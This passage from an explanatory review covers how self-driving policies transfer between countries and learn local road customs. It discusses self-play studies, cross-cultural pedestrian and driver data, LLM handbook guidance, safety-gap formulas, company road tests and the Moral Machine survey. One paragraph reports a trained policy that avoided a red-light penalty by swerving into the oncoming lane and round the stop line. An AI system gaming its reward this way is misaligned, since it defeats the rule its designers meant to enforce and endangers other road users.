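A second project, *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), reached a conclusion that seems hard to reconcile with NOMAD's. The team, mostly at the company Applied Intuition, trained driving policies entirely by self-play, with no recordings of human drivers and no cloned starting policy. They took only the road maps from existing datasets and filled them with generated traffic.

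To test transfer, researchers trained five policies on different sets of maps: Waymo's recordings from the United States, nuPlan's US cities, Las Vegas alone, all of nuPlan including Singapore, and five synthetic towns from the simulator CARLA. They ran each policy on maps from other places without further training. The policy trained on nuPlan's US cities had trained only on right-hand traffic, and people in Singapore drive on the left. It scored 0.747 for realism there, against 0.748 for the policy whose training included Singapore. The Waymo policy, also trained without left-hand traffic, scored 0.753.

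Differences this small mean little. Each score averages only about 100 scenes, and the realism score of recorded human driving differed by 0.002 even between Wang and colleagues' two sets of 800 Singapore scenes. Training on Singapore's roads therefore made no detectable difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that their policies learn to follow the direction of the local lanes instead of always keeping right.

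Realism alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, because none of the nine features records which side of the road a car is on. The second measure is stronger evidence. It takes the lowest of four safety scores, including one for driving in the right direction, so a car on the wrong side cannot make up for it with its other scores. The five policies averaged 0.833 on this measure in Singapore. Four of them had trained only on right-hand maps, and those four would have averaged at least 0.79 even if the fifth had scored a perfect 1. That is among the highest averages for any of the places tested.

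NOMAD's Boston policy practised by self-play but still drove badly in Singapore, while TerraZero's American policies drove there as well as a policy trained there. Several differences between the projects could explain the different results.

The most obvious explanation is the maps. NOMAD's Boston policy was trained on 3,200 scenes from one city, while nuPlan's US cities make up most of a collection of about 262,000 scenes. A policy trained on many road layouts is less likely to encounter an unfamiliar one. But the amount of map data can't be the whole explanation, because the CARLA policy was trained on only five invented towns and its average realism across all the test places was 0.720, compared with 0.731 for the best policy. Variety between cities doesn't seem essential either, because the Las Vegas policy transferred about as well as the others. None of the five policies was trained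 on Boston alone, which has the fewest scenes of the four nuPlan cities.

Randomisation may matter more. For each training episode, TerraZero draws new values for each vehicle's size, acceleration, steering and reward weights. It also adds parked cars, crashes, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians. NOMAD's Boston-only run replayed the starting positions of recorded scenes, so the policy could do well by learning habits that suit Boston. Wu and colleagues credit the randomised vehicles and rewards for the left-hand result, but their transfer study compares only training maps and has no run with the randomisation switched off.

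The rewards differ too. TerraZero applies a small penalty at every step, proportional to the angle between the car and its lane's direction of travel. NOMAD rewards the policy only for arriving without colliding or leaving the road, not for following a lane. On American maps, keeping right and following lane directions produce nearly the same driving, so either habit could earn NOMAD's reward. TerraZero's reward depends on the lane directions, and its policy observes the direction of nearby lanes. For the side of the road in particular, this may be the most likely explanation, but nobody has tested it.

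NOMAD's policy also starts as a copy of Boston's drivers, and the KL penalty keeps it close to them. This could make it retain Boston's habits, a problem that doesn't apply to TerraZero's policies. Wang and colleagues trained a policy without the cloned start, but on Singapore's map. Training one on Boston's map and testing it in Singapore would show whether the copied habits are to blame.

The two projects may disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. NOMAD's largest gain is in success, which TerraZero's transfer study does not report. In NOMAD's results for Singapore, the Boston policy and the locally cloned policy differ by 13 points of success but only 0.02 of realism, so policies with similar realism can still drive differently. The projects' realism scores, 0.747 for TerraZero and 0.757 to 0.770 for NOMAD, aren't comparable either, because the cars have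 different goals. NOMAD's cars drive to the place the human driver reached, which makes their routes resemble the human ones, while TerraZero's cars drive to random goals.

For now, it is reasonable to believe that a driving policy can follow left-hand lanes without having trained on any, and that a policy trained narrowly in one city often can't. It is still unclear what makes the difference. Running one of TerraZero's American policies through Wang and colleagues' Singapore test would settle part of the question.

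### Which rules appear without a reward

Both projects concern roads more than how drivers behave towards other people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) studies that behaviour. The researchers work at the University of Tartu in Estonia and want to put a self-driving car on that city's streets. They trained two policies by self-play, without human driving data, on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. The reward covers reaching waypoints, avoiding collisions and road edges, stopping at red lights, comfort, and keeping to the middle and direction of the lane. It has no term for giving way to other cars or to pedestrians.

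The team then placed the better-performing of the two policies in hand-made traffic situations and judged its behaviour by eye. In 128 of them, a car had to turn but began in the wrong lane, and it moved to the correct lane before turning in all but one. The policy handled right of way less well. In 63 situations, two cars approached a junction or roundabout at speeds that would make them collide, and the car on the side road had a yield line in front of it. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road wrongly yielded in 59 per cent of cases. When Sisask and colleagues hid the yield lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one of the 63.

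This result is easy to overlook because there were no collisions. Both cars ran the same policy, so they settled who should go first in a way that suited both. A human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, and may not be looking for an offer to go first. The problem will not show up in a simulator that contains only copies of the policy, and in NOMAD's main tests the policy also drives every moving car.

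The policy had mixed results with pedestrians. In 64 situations, a person stood at the side of the road waiting to use a crosswalk, and the policy stopped for them in 39 per cent of cases. The team then had the person walk across. The policy stopped in 14 per cent of cases, drove across behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent, and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and driving behind the pedestrian as yielding, which gives 85 per cent.

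That figure depends on what counts as yielding. Passing behind someone who is already walking avoids a collision, but may alarm a pedestrian who expects cars to stop. A strict reading of the custom requires a full stop, which only 14 per cent got. The 39 per cent is harder to explain, since the reward gives no reason to stop for someone standing still. The policy may have learned to be careful around roadside objects that might move, because pedestrians in its training did cross the road. Its inputs don't include object type, so it also can't distinguish a pedestrian from any other small, slow object.

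The rules that appeared on their own help a driver arrive without an accident. Turning from the correct lane avoids crossing someone's path, and hitting a pedestrian is itself a crash. The rules that failed to appear determine who goes first, and in self-play any order works as long as the copies of the policy agree on it. These rules also vary the most between places. A self-play reward of this kind would not teach a policy the difference between the two towns in the earlier example.

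Rewarding a policy for following a rule does not guarantee that it will follow the rule as intended either. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line spans only the lanes that enter the junction. They tested the policy in CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84 per cent occurred because CARLA defines the offence differently. In the other 16 per cent, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane and gone round the end of the line.

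Each policy had about 600,000 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system whose approach Sisask and colleagues followed. Gigaflow had almost no red-light or stop-sign violations in the same simulator, so a larger policy or longer training might do better, and Sisask and colleagues list scale as one remedy. But yielding to the side road produced no penalty in their training, so it is hard to see why a larger policy would stop doing it. Their other remedies are explicit rewards, such as a penalty for driving past someone who is waiting to cross, and some human driving data. They say they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a line, which a reward for yielding would need.

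### What a map carries and what it leaves out

A lane-level map gives a simulator the lane positions, the direction of traffic (and so which side of the road to drive on), the road width and the legal turns. The experiments suggest that a policy can learn the rest of the layout by practising on the map in simulation, or perhaps needs no practice there if its earlier training was varied enough.

A policy's driving also depends on how well the map is annotated. NOMAD's maps do not show where people park along the kerb, so its generated scenes rarely contain rows of parked cars, and the trained policy drives so cautiously around real ones that it sometimes fails to arrive in time. Cars that start in an unmapped car park drive erratically. Tartu's map uses the same symbol for stop signs and yield signs. Sisask and colleagues treated them all as yield signs, since those are more common there,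 so the policy drove through many stop signs in CARLA. Wu and colleagues' method requires a detailed map.

Even a perfect map would not record what drivers expect of each other. Wang and colleagues list among NOMAD's limits differences in "local driving culture and social conventions", which map structure alone does not capture well. Their measure of realism might not detect the problem, because it compares movements and does not directly account for horns, signals or gestures of courtesy. A policy trained on Singapore's map learns which lane to drive in, but it may not learn what local drivers mean by flashing their headlights.

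## How can a driving policy learn local road customs?

Engineers have tried four sources for teaching a policy the customs that a map leaves out: recordings of local drivers, a few numbers fitted to such recordings, the text of the local driving handbook, and safety limits set separately for each region. How much a policy needs these sources depends on how far customs differ between places. Sprenger, Hell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany* that comparisons between countries are scarce and complicated to make on real streets.

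### How far behaviour on the road differs

Some of the largest measured differences concern pedestrians. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed people at three crossings in Strasbourg, France, and four in Nagoya, Japan, all with traffic lights and a 50 km/h speed limit. Across 5,445 crossings, 41.9 per cent of pedestrians in Strasbourg crossed on red, compared with 2.1 per cent in Nagoya. These figures include people who reached the kerb on green and had no chance to break the rule. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3 per cent in Strasbourg crossed before the light changed, compared with 5.7 per cent in Nagoya.

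A program that learned to predict pedestrians in Nagoya would expect nearly everyone at a red light to wait. In Strasbourg, that prediction would be wrong for three in four people. The danger depends on how near the next car was, which the percentages don't include, and many of the Strasbourg pedestrians may have crossed an empty road.

In an earlier study, the same team found that 67 per cent of French and 6.9 per cent of Japanese pedestrians crossed on red when nobody else was close by. Having other people nearby seems to reduce rule-breaking from these rates by about a third in France and by more than two thirds in Japan. Pelé and colleagues attribute this to conformity, and suggest that people in Japan fear criticism more than a fine. If so, waiting on red in Nagoya is a norm and not just a cautious habit, but the team watched people without asking what they thought.

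The study covers one city in each country, and the researchers want to repeat it at other sites. One of the Nagoya crossings spans six lanes, and people cross on red less often on wide roads, so the choice of sites may explain a little of the twentyfold difference but can hardly explain most of it.

The gaps in traffic that pedestrians accept also differ between countries. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) uses data from people in the two countries who crossed a simulated road. The participants in Japan were more cautious and waited for larger gaps. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so the difference may be larger or smaller on real streets.

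The best comparison of drivers across cities comes from the nuPlan recordings of three American cities and Singapore. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) measured the distance between the recording car and the vehicle ahead. This distance varied a lot between cities, and was shorter in Boston than in Pittsburgh. The recording car's driver chose the distance, so the differences may partly reflect how the data company's staff drive.

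The team then fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, to each city's traffic. They tried many combinations of its settings and kept the one whose simulated cars stayed closest to the recorded positions. When a car travels at the same speed as the one ahead, the formula gives it a desired gap:

desired gap = minimum gap + speed × headway time

| City | Minimum gap (m) | Headway time (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum deceleration (m/s²) | Desired gap at 18 km/h (m) |
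|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that drivers in Boston and Las Vegas tailgate more than those in Pittsburgh and Singapore. The fitted settings support this for Las Vegas, but for Boston only in traffic that is almost standing still. Boston's simulated cars stop closer to the car in front than Pittsburgh's do, but above 1 metre per second their longer headway time makes them keep further back.

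The deceleration figures are also hard to take literally. At 0.5 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h would need 28 seconds to stop, and people in Las Vegas certainly brake harder. The settings are the combination that makes the formula fit best, but several quite different combinations may fit almost as well, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found for bargaining behaviour. The settings are some evidence that traffic differs between cities, but they don't identify each city's customs.

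These numbers show no clear divide between countries. Boston has the same fitted headway time as Singapore, and Pittsburgh the same as Las Vegas. Pelé and colleagues also found differences within their samples. With both cities pooled, 40.6 per cent of men's crossings were on red, compared with 25.7 per cent of women's, and people in their twenties broke the rule most. They cite earlier work in which ultra-Orthodox pedestrians broke crossing rules more often than secular ones. A policy tuned to a whole country, such as France or the United States, would therefore still be wrong about many of the people it meets.

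### Training on local recordings

Recordings of local drivers contain unwritten practices, but these recordings are expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, developed at the chip maker Qualcomm, for driving models that turn camera images directly into a planned path.

RoCA starts with a collection of 7,168 paths that human drivers took, sorted into 112 groups such as particular kinds of left turn. For each path, it learns a reference point that represents the kind of scene in which the path makes sense. When the car meets a new scene, a statistical method called a Gaussian process compares the scene with the reference points and predicts a path by combining the paths that belong to the most similar ones. It also calculates how uncertain the prediction is:

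variance = κ(*e*, *e*) − κ(*e*, *B*) κ(*B*, *B*)⁻¹ κ(*B*, *e*) + noise

Here *e* is the new scene, *B* is the set of reference points in the matching group, and κ measures similarity. If *B* has only one reference point and identical scenes have a similarity of 1, the variance is 1 − *k*² plus noise, where *k* is the similarity between the new scene and the reference. The variance is 0.19 plus noise when *k* = 0.9, and 0.96 plus noise when *k* = 0.2.

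In the new city, engineers can use this in two ways. If they have the paths that local drivers took, they train on those paths and use RoCA's predictions as an additional guide. If they have only camera images, they train the driving model to match RoCA's predictions. Yasarla and colleagues tested both on nuScenes, a public dataset of 28,000 samples from Boston and Singapore. They compared each planned path with what the human driver did over the next three seconds. The results for one driving model, SparseDrive, moved from Boston to Singapore, were:

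| Training | Average distance from the human path (m) | Planned paths that collide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 0.904 | 0.174 |
| Boston only, with RoCA | 0.791 | 0.154 |
| RoCA on Singapore images, without human paths | 0.711 | 0.132 |
| Ordinary further training on Singapore paths | 0.544 | 0.114 |
| RoCA with Singapore paths | 0.492 | 0.096 |

On the first driving model, local paths made the largest difference. Ordinary further training with them brought the planned path closer to the human one than RoCA did without them. On a second, weaker model, RoCA without local paths did better than ordinary training with them, so the ranking depends on the model.

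The team also tested whether uncertainty can identify the most useful recordings. They trained on the 5, 10 or 15 per cent of Singapore samples with the highest variance and compared the results with training on random samples of the same size. The highest-variance 10 per cent gave an average error of 0.604 metres, against 0.633 metres for a random 15 per cent. Selecting samples by variance therefore reduced the data needed by at least a third in this case.

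But this way of choosing scenes can miss local customs. The variance is calculated from the scenes and not the paths, so a scene gets a high variance when it looks unfamiliar, not when local people respond to it differently. In the earlier example of two towns, RoCA would assign a low variance to a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in town B and probably leave the scene out, although that recording would show B's norm. A random sample would at least include such scenes as often as they occur. Training on images alone cannot reveal the norm either, because the paths RoCA uses as its guide come from the source city.

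One remedy, which Yasarla and colleagues did not try, would be to select the recordings in which the local driver's path departs most from the predicted one. The drivers' paths must be known before the recordings are selected, but a car can easily log its own position.

Their test also provides little evidence about customs because the models never drove. The software scored each planned path against a recording, in which nobody reacts to the plan. Most nuScenes scenes are simple, so a model could misjudge every encounter with a waiting pedestrian without much effect on the average score. Training on local paths is a form of cloning, so it copies drivers' habits along with their norms.

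### Fitting a few numbers

If traffic in two cities differs mainly in how closely and how abruptly people drive, a planner may be able to adapt by changing only a few numbers. Vasudevan and colleagues built a planner called AdaptiveDriver on this idea. It proposes many paths along different lines and at different speeds, simulates how the surrounding traffic would respond to each, scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and drives the best one.

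The method adapts the simulated traffic. A neural network takes in a map of the lanes within 100 metres and two seconds of the nearby vehicles' movements, and predicts the Intelligent Driver Model settings that suit the traffic. In one version, the network uses the settings fitted to each city. In the other, the team fitted settings to each training recording separately, grouped the results into 16 clusters regardless of city, and trained the network to pick a cluster.

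Both versions beat PDM-C, the planner AdaptiveDriver builds on, which assumes that every other car keeps a constant speed. On the harder of nuPlan's two test sets, with other cars reacting, PDM-C scored 75.18 out of 100, while AdaptiveDriver scored 78.02 with city settings and 78.87 with the 16 clusters. Sixteen clusters also worked better than fewer, including four, the number of cities, which suggests that the same kinds of driving behaviour occur in different cities. The study of pedestrians in Germany and Japan likewise found that automatic clustering improved its predictions of gaps and walking paths.

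Vasudevan and colleagues then left each city out of the training data in turn. The score in the omitted city fell by 0.04 to 0.40 points compared with training on all four. Singapore's score fell by only 0.08 points, even though the network had learned from American cities alone.

These tiny losses may mean that the American recordings already contained every kind of behaviour that occurs in Singapore, or that the settings hardly affect the score. The second explanation fits the finding that giving the planner the best-fitting settings instead of the network's guesses raised its score by only about 0.1 points. NuPlan's simulator also moves the other cars using a formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings fixed in advance. A planner that assumes this formula will predict those cars better than one that assumes constant speed, whichever city's settings it uses. The team reports no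 run that uses the formula without adaptation, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting.

Unlike RoCA, the method can adjust within seconds to the drivers around the car, without training on local data or being told which city it is in. This avoids some of the problems with group averages, since it can predict cautious behavior for a cautious driver in Boston.

However, this approach can learn only a narrow range of behavior. Its five settings cover a driver's preferred speed, following distance, acceleration and braking, but not who goes first at a junction or how someone reacts to a horn. The simulated cars respond only to the vehicle directly ahead, and they change lanes or merge only as they did in the recording. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that more data may not help much because the formula itself limits what can be learned.

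AdaptiveDriver also uses local behaviour mainly to predict what other people will do, and does not treat the local following distance as a rule for its own car. A planner could predict perfectly that Las Vegas drivers leave a 3.5-metre gap and still leave 10 metres itself, because choosing whose norm to follow is a separate decision.

### Reading the local handbook

A third approach requires no recordings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, gave GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, the driving handbook for the place where the car is. Their system, LLaDA, takes four texts: the driver's current plan, the handbook, a description of the scene, and a description of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. It proceeds in three steps:

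1. GPT-4 turns the plan and the unexpected event into one or two keywords.
2. A search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the plan in light of these paragraphs.

For example, a driver from California plans to turn right on a red light in New York City and hears a honk. LLaDA's search finds the paragraph that forbids the turn there, and the new plan is to wait. In another example, drivers behind an American in the left lane of a German motorway keep honking, and LLaDA advises the American to move right because the left lane is for overtaking.

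In the second example, a honk, which is one way locals punish a broken norm, prompts the system to look for a rule the driver may have missed. But someone has to notice the honk and describe it to the system. Li and colleagues leave automatic detection for later work. The handbook also has to contain the relevant rule. If people honk because the driver left too large a gap at a merge, the handbook may not cover it.

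The measured benefit of LLaDA's guidance was small for a planner trained on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested in Boston. With the guidance, the planner's average distance from the human path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.56 per cent. A three-second path on an ordinary street rarely depends on a rule that differs between the two cities, so this test could hardly have shown a large gain. It also provides little evidence that the method works.

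Twenty-four people, three quarters of them from the United States, rated eight of LLaDA's instructions in a survey that supplied the local law. They judged that the instruction strictly followed the law in about 70 per cent of answers, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83 per cent. A further check found no dangerous advice in 200 examples about stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and people crossing. The correct advice in these situations is much the same everywhere, so the check did not test how well LLaDA adapts to a place.

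One of LLaDA's published examples seems to be wrong. When an emergency vehicle approaches on a German motorway, LLaDA's instruction is to move right. Li and colleagues describe pulling over to the right as the American rule, which is not standard in Germany. German drivers form a corridor by moving left if they are in the leftmost lane and right if they are in any other, so the instruction is wrong for drivers in the leftmost lane. Someone who learned to drive in California would find this mistake hard to spot.

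The system was also too slow to control a car, and it was sensitive to errors in the scene description. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a similar system today would probably be more accurate. Even a better model could not learn a custom from a handbook that omits it. The model might have learned some of these customs from other text, such as travel guides and drivers' forums, but those reports would need checking against how people drive in that place.

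### Setting safety limits for each region

Engineers can also leave a policy as it is and put adjustable limits around it. The best-known set of such limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its main formula gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

safe gap = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*c*)

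The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The formula assumes the worst plausible case, in which the front car brakes at rate *c* and the rear car accelerates at rate *a* during its reaction time ρ, then brakes at a rate of at least *b*.

If both cars travel at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 m/s², the safe gap is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 6.25, or about 14.1 metres. In a region where *c* is set to 6 m/s², the gap would be about 12 metres. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model like this should include, such as how hard the car ahead may brake. The people who apply the standard choose the values.

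Adjusting these settings is a poor way to match a local habit. The fitted Las Vegas settings give a desired gap of 6 metres at 10 metres per second, less than half the safe gap of 14 metres. If local drivers do follow that closely, others may keep moving into the space in front of a car that leaves the safe gap. To reduce the safe gap to 6 metres by changing *c* alone, engineers would have to assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than about 3.5 m/s². Cars brake about twice that hard in an emergency stop on a dry road. Following closely works for local drivers because hard braking is rare, but the formula is meant to keep the gap safe when it happens.

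Regional settings can therefore express how much risk a regulator or company accepts, but somebody has to choose them, because the method does not learn them from local people. The method does offer some protection when a policy misjudges a custom. One of its rules is that right of way is given and not taken, so a car with priority must still avoid hitting someone who goes first. But in Sisask and colleagues' test, the cars needed to learn that a driver with priority should normally use it, which a safety limit does not teach.

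### Practising among people with other customs

Self-play did not teach Sisask and colleagues' policy who should go first. One alternative is to fill the simulator with people who behave as locals do. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, trained simulated pedestrians for this purpose in CARLA. The pedestrians learn by trial and error, not by copying recordings of real people. To reflect human limits, they estimate distances imprecisely, reconsider what to do every 0.3 seconds, and react after a delay of about a third of a second.

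The pedestrian can stop, walk, run or step back. It earns 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 for being hit. It also receives small penalties for time, running, stepping back and coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. These rewards led it to develop several habits that researchers have recorded in people. For example, it accepts smaller gaps in traffic after a long wait, and sets off earlier when a car brakes early and stops further away.

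The last of these habits matters for a driving policy because pedestrians take the way a car stops as a signal. In the human experiment the researchers used for comparison, people started crossing sooner when a fast car stopped 8 metres from the crossing than when it stopped 4 metres away. A policy that always stops at the last moment may obey the law but leave pedestrians unsure whether the car will stop.

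The researchers then moved the trained pedestrian to a different map with similar traffic. It crossed successfully 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent on the original map, but vehicles hit it 9.5 per cent of the time, up from 7.5 per cent. Further training on the new map raised its success rate to 86.3 per cent and reduced collisions to 8.2 per cent. In the remaining cases it did not cross within the time limit.

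A second move changed how drivers behave. On the original map, the researchers had switched off yielding, so cars stopped for traffic lights and for each other but never for a pedestrian. In the new setting, there were fewer drivers, and they drove more slowly and yielded much more. The pedestrian had few collisions there even before further training. After further training, it hesitated less, gave up fewer crossings halfway, ran and stepped back less, and mostly walked straight across. Wang, Ebel and colleagues describe these changes in words and a chart without giving percentages.

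The reward stayed the same, so the pedestrian's behaviour changed because the drivers around it had changed. When drivers stop, waiting at the kerb only wastes time. An agent can learn a custom this way without demonstrations, from the consequences of acting on the wrong expectation. Presumably a driving policy could do the same in a simulator with pedestrians who step out confidently or drivers who punish hesitation.

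The researchers invented the new setting, however, rather than basing it on measurements from any country. Three features changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of yielding from that of slower or lighter traffic. The collision rates are well below the 23.3 per cent of CARLA's standard pedestrian but still far higher than in real life, so a policy trained among these pedestrians would learn from unrealistic behaviour.

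To imitate a particular town, somebody must first measure how often its drivers yield and write that into the simulator, so the simulator cannot be used to discover the custom itself. Once the custom has been measured, the simulator can show how people would adapt to it, including in situations too rare or dangerous to record.

### What companies report from new countries

Companies that sell driving software mostly adapt it with local road tests, and most accounts of how well this works come from the companies themselves. Global Times' *Momenta becomes first Chinese firm to secure Germany-wide L4 road testing permit* relies on information from Momenta, a Chinese developer, about a permit to test self-driving cars throughout Germany. It also reports that WeRide, another Chinese developer, has begun testing and adapting a driver-assistance system in Germany, France and Japan. Neither a permit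 nor the start of testing shows how well the software handles local customs.

Momenta and the car maker JAECOO also claim that a car drove 11.38 km through Paris on 12 October 2026 without its safety driver having to take over. The route included the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe. According to Motorionline's *JAECOO 7 e Momenta*, which follows the companies' press release, this roundabout is difficult because twelve avenues meet at a ring without lane markings, and cars on the ring must give way to cars entering it. At most roundabouts, the entering cars give way. The Paris rule is written down, but a driver also has to judge when others will insist on it.

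A single 11.38 km drive without a takeover is weak evidence. If takeovers occur at random, a system that needs one every 4 km on average would still complete that distance without any about 6 per cent of the time. The companies may also have driven the route before. Momenta attributes its system's grasp of local rules and habits to years of road tests in Europe.

The same week, the Chinese car maker BYD invited journalists to ride through Paris in a test car from its Denza brand. BYD plans to offer the car's assisted-driving system in Europe from 2027, with the driver responsible at all times. LaPresse's *Byd, ecco come sara la guida assistita in città dal 2027* (2026) describes a car that stops at red lights, gives way when entering roundabouts, and lets pedestrians and cyclists pass.

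Le Journal de l'Automobile's *BYD s'active sur la conduite autonome en Europe pour 2027* (2026) reports mixed results after BYD's engineers had driven more than 10,000 km in Paris to teach the system French traffic law, signs and driving habits. The car went round the Arc de Triomphe without help from the driver. Later it stopped at a green light for pedestrians who were waiting on the pavement, and then tried to set off when the light turned red. Elsewhere it cut in front of people who were already on a crossing and had the right to be there.

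These two journalists' impressions of short rides can't establish an error rate, but the French reporter saw the kind of errors that a map would not prevent. The car had apparently learned that drivers sometimes stop for people at the kerb, but not when those people expect them to. An engineer on the project told the reporter that getting from 0 to 70 per cent is fairly easy but the later stages are very complex.

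## What does the Moral Machine show about differences between countries?

Researchers can compare following distances and crossing habits by watching the street, but they have to ask people about moral trade-offs, because few drivers ever have to choose whom to hit and those who do rarely have time to think. The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since trained models on these answers and tested language models with the same dilemmas.

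### Two crashes and nine factors

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. Two pictures show who will die if the car stays on course and who will die if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

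The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or overweight, and of high or low social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

A session consists of 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one entirely random. The software also picks the three situation factors at random in every dilemma. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

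The site opened in English in June 2016, and the team added nine more languages by March 2017. About 2.3 million people took part, and the team worked out their countries from their internet addresses. An optional questionnaire asked participants about themselves, and 492,921 filled it in. Most of these were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

The visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" That gets closer to a norm than the cooking game did, because the answer is about what ought to happen. But it is still a personal opinion, and nobody asked the visitors what they thought other people in their country expected.

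### How the team measured a preference

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, for example, the AMCE is the probability that respondents spare a young group minus the probability that they spare an old group, averaged over the other factors that vary in the dilemmas.

Suppose, with invented counts, that 1,000 dilemmas set children against old people. In half of them the children survive if the car stays on course, and in the other half they survive if it swerves:

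| | Respondents spare the children | Respondents spare the old people |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course saves the children (500 dilemmas) | 390 | 110 |
| Swerving saves the children (500 dilemmas) | 350 | 150 |

The children survive in 78 per cent of the first set and 70 per cent of the second, an average of 74 per cent. The old people survive in 22 and 30 per cent, an average of 26 per cent. The AMCE for age is the difference, 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

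The same counts also give an AMCE for staying on course. Respondents chose to stay on course 390 + 150 = 540 times and to swerve 460 times, so this AMCE is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. Because the software randomly assigns which group is in the car's path, neither effect distorts the estimate of the other.

Each age dilemma has a younger group on one side and an older group on the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If *p* is the share of choices that spare the young, then

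AMCE = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The published average marginal component effect (AMCE) for age is 0.49, which means that respondents spared the young in about 75 per cent of choices. This average would be the same if everyone spared the young three times out of four or if half the respondents always did so and the other half ignored age.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the designers pair. Awad and colleagues expect that five of the effects would halve if half the dilemmas set a group against itself, such as old people against old people. Each side would survive half the time in those dilemmas, which would lower the young group's survival rate from 75 per cent to about 62 and raise the old group's from 25 per cent to about 38, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

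### What respondents everywhere preferred

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Of these, Awad and colleagues give an exact value only for age, but their chart shows roughly 0.6 for humans over pets and roughly 0.5 for more lives over fewer. The preference for staying on course was very weak, at 0.06, which means people chose it about 53 times in 100.

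Respondents' age, gender, education, income, politics and religion changed these results only slightly, and the largest effects were below 0.1. In general, no characteristic split respondents into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, though men were a little less inclined to do so. More religious respondents were more inclined to spare humans over pets.

### Three clusters of countries

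To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine AMCEs for each. They then converted every value into a standard score:

standard score = (country's AMCE − average of all countries) / (typical spread between countries)

A clustering program started with each country on its own and repeatedly merged the groups that were most alike. This produced three large clusters:

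- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries with a Confucian tradition, as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains the Latin American countries of Central and South America, along with France and some territories that France once ruled.

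The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing high-status characters were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and stronger preferences for women and for fit people. All three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing pedestrians over passengers and to sparing people who cross legally. The same clusters appeared when the team used only answers from visitors who saw the pictures but didn't open the written descriptions, so wording and translation probably don't explain them.

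Converting preferences to standard scores can make small differences between countries look large. Respondents' preference for staying on course differed between countries by less than a tenth, while their preference for humans over pets differed by about four tenths. After the conversion, both preferences count equally towards the distance between two countries, so two countries can end up in different clusters partly because of a gap that would change only a few choices in every hundred.

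The clusters agree moderately well with a well-known map that uses surveys of values to sort countries into nine cultural regions. When the team divided the countries into nine finer groups, about 59 per cent belonged to the region that was most common in their group, far more than random grouping produced. Some of the other placements are odd. Vietnam is grouped with the United States and Britain, Brazil with Russia and Poland, and Sri Lanka with Switzerland and Sweden.

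Small samples may explain some of these. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. With two age dilemmas each, 101 people make about 200 choices, so the age AMCE has a standard error of about 0.06. A country whose true value is 0.50 could easily come out at 0.40 or 0.60 by chance.

### Differences of degree and of direction

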